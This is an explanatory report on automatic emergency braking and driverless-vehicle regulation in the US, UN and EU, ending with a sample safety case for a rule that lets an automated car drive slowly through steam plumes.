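In US federal regulations, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* includes two tests for needless braking, though manufacturers do not have to meet the standard yet. In one test, a car drives at 80 km/h in daylight towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart. In both, any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

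Neither test involves anything that a steam classifier would remove. Testers do not run them when fog, smoke, ash or other particulate affects visibility, when the temperature is below freezing, or where the car would pass under a bridge or sign. The standard also has tests, run under the same conditions, in which the car must not hit vehicle or pedestrian dummies. A filter that deleted pedestrians only in steam could pass every test, though one that also deleted them on clear days would probably fail the dummy tests.

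The 0.25 g limit applies to peak deceleration, so it does not restrict how long gentle braking lasts. One second of braking just below the limit slows the car by almost 9 km/h.

Under the same standard, the car must warn its operator if it adjusts its performance so far that it no longer meets the braking requirements. With a few exceptions, manufacturers may not provide a control that puts the system in such a mode. One exception covers activating another vehicle system that would impair the emergency braking. Uber might have relied on an exception like this to disable Volvo's conflicting braking system. Complying with the standard would not by itself prevent a repeat.

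The requirements are due to apply to most new light vehicles from September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 1, 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency cited preliminary tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts a new rule, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the extension as settled.

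Carmakers object to the standard partly because they expect more needless braking. The industry's main trade group has sued to block it, and the case is on hold. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes the group's president as saying the current standard would make cars "unpredictable and erratic". The group considers it unrealistic to require cars to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h. More needless braking is plausible, since a faster car has to decide from farther away and with less evidence. But the tests with the steel plate and the two parked vehicles would detect only a small part of that problem.

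This standard does not cover heavy trucks. Truckers have complained that their trucks brake automatically for the shadows of overpasses, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line. NHTSA has been investigating false braking in some Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a driverless car's perception software before release. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* reports. It may still publish guidance. In October it gave a UN working group a list of possible chapters, including safety cases, work zones and emergency responders, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

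A UN forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They are not yet binding law. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object to the draft regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries that, like the United States, do not use the UN's approval system.

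The UN rules rely more on the company's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Whether a removal rule is accepted would therefore depend on the company's argument for it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes the core requirement as freedom from unreasonable risk and driving at least as safely as a competent and careful person. This supports removing some obstacles, because a careful driver does not stop for every exhaust plume, but it also counts against driving through a thick plume at full speed.

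The experts who finalised the UN text also discussed what a car should have to respond to. One proposal would have included animals in the definition of other road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The group left the question for a later meeting. Designers of removal rules face the same question when they decide which solid objects are harmless enough to hit.

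Material on AI that GlobalAutoRegs summarises treats a retrained system as a new version, which needs fresh validation and a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. A company therefore could not release a retrained steam classifier without both steps.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Warehouse vehicles and many other mobile machines come under the EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the current directive on January 20, 2027. The new regulation will require an autonomous mobile machine either to work inside a protected enclosure or to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a danger.

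The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a classifier that stops learning before the machine is sold. A manufacturer can avoid this uncertainty by keeping the classifier out of the safety function.

### A safety case for the cold street

The outline below is for a cautious version of the steam rule, in which the car slows to 16 km/h (10 mph) when it detects a plume. It may drive through only if the classifier labels the plume as steam and the safety layer's lidar measures the road behind it, with no gap in the measurements large enough to hide a person. This see-through check uses simple geometry and no learning. If either condition fails, the car treats the plume as solid and stops. The classifier can therefore cause an extra stop but cannot clear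 the way by itself. The figures come from the earlier examples, and a company would replace them with its own.

| Claim | Argument and evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through steam under this rule adds no unreasonable risk | All the claims below hold, and an assessor from outside the project agrees | Any claim below fails |
| The rule acts only where the company has tested it | A simple component blocks it in fog, near roadworks, at emergency scenes and on roads with limits above 50 km/h | The log contains a removal outside these limits |
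| The team has rated the hazard correctly | Removing a person is S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D | The team lowered the exposure by counting only people in steam |
| The classifier cannot defeat the brakes | The safety layer reads unfiltered lidar points. Engineers force the classifier to answer "steam" every time, and the car still stops for solid objects | One forced answer prevents a stop, or the two share a processor that the classifier can overload |
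| The see-through check finds people in plumes | In about 750 varied trials, with dummies standing, crouching and lying down, it misses none | It misses one dummy, or most trials repeat the same position and clothing |
| The team has dealt with the known triggering conditions | Smoke is a separate class that the car never enters. If a wet road returns no pulses, the space counts as unknown | Silent running finds a kind of cloud that is not on the team's list |
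| The car can stop if something appears | At 16 km/h it needs less than 4 metres on a dry road | Steam has frozen on the road. At a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the car needs almost 9 metres |
| Permission ends automatically | It expires after a few seconds, after any new detection, or when the lidar loses the road behind the plume | A test interrupts the view and the car keeps going |
| The rule stays safe after release | Auditors check a random sample of removals, and one confirmed false removal withdraws the rule from every car | Reviewers miss more than 10% of the known objects mixed into the sample |
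| Updates do not invalidate the evidence | Any change that could alter a removal returns the rule to silent running | The company releases a retrained classifier on the strength of the old results |

Stopping distance needs particular attention because steam is most visible on days when roads are most likely to be icy. The company could lower the speed further in freezing weather, or let the car enter a plume only if it can stop within the distance the lidar has measured as clear.

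An assessor should examine the see-through check most closely, since the whole ASIL D requirement is assigned to it. The check also limits how useful the rule can be, because a plume too thick for the lidar still stops the car, however confident the classifier is. These plumes may cause the longest stops. To let the car through them, the company would have to place the ASIL D requirement on the classifier and find another way to show that nobody is inside the plume.
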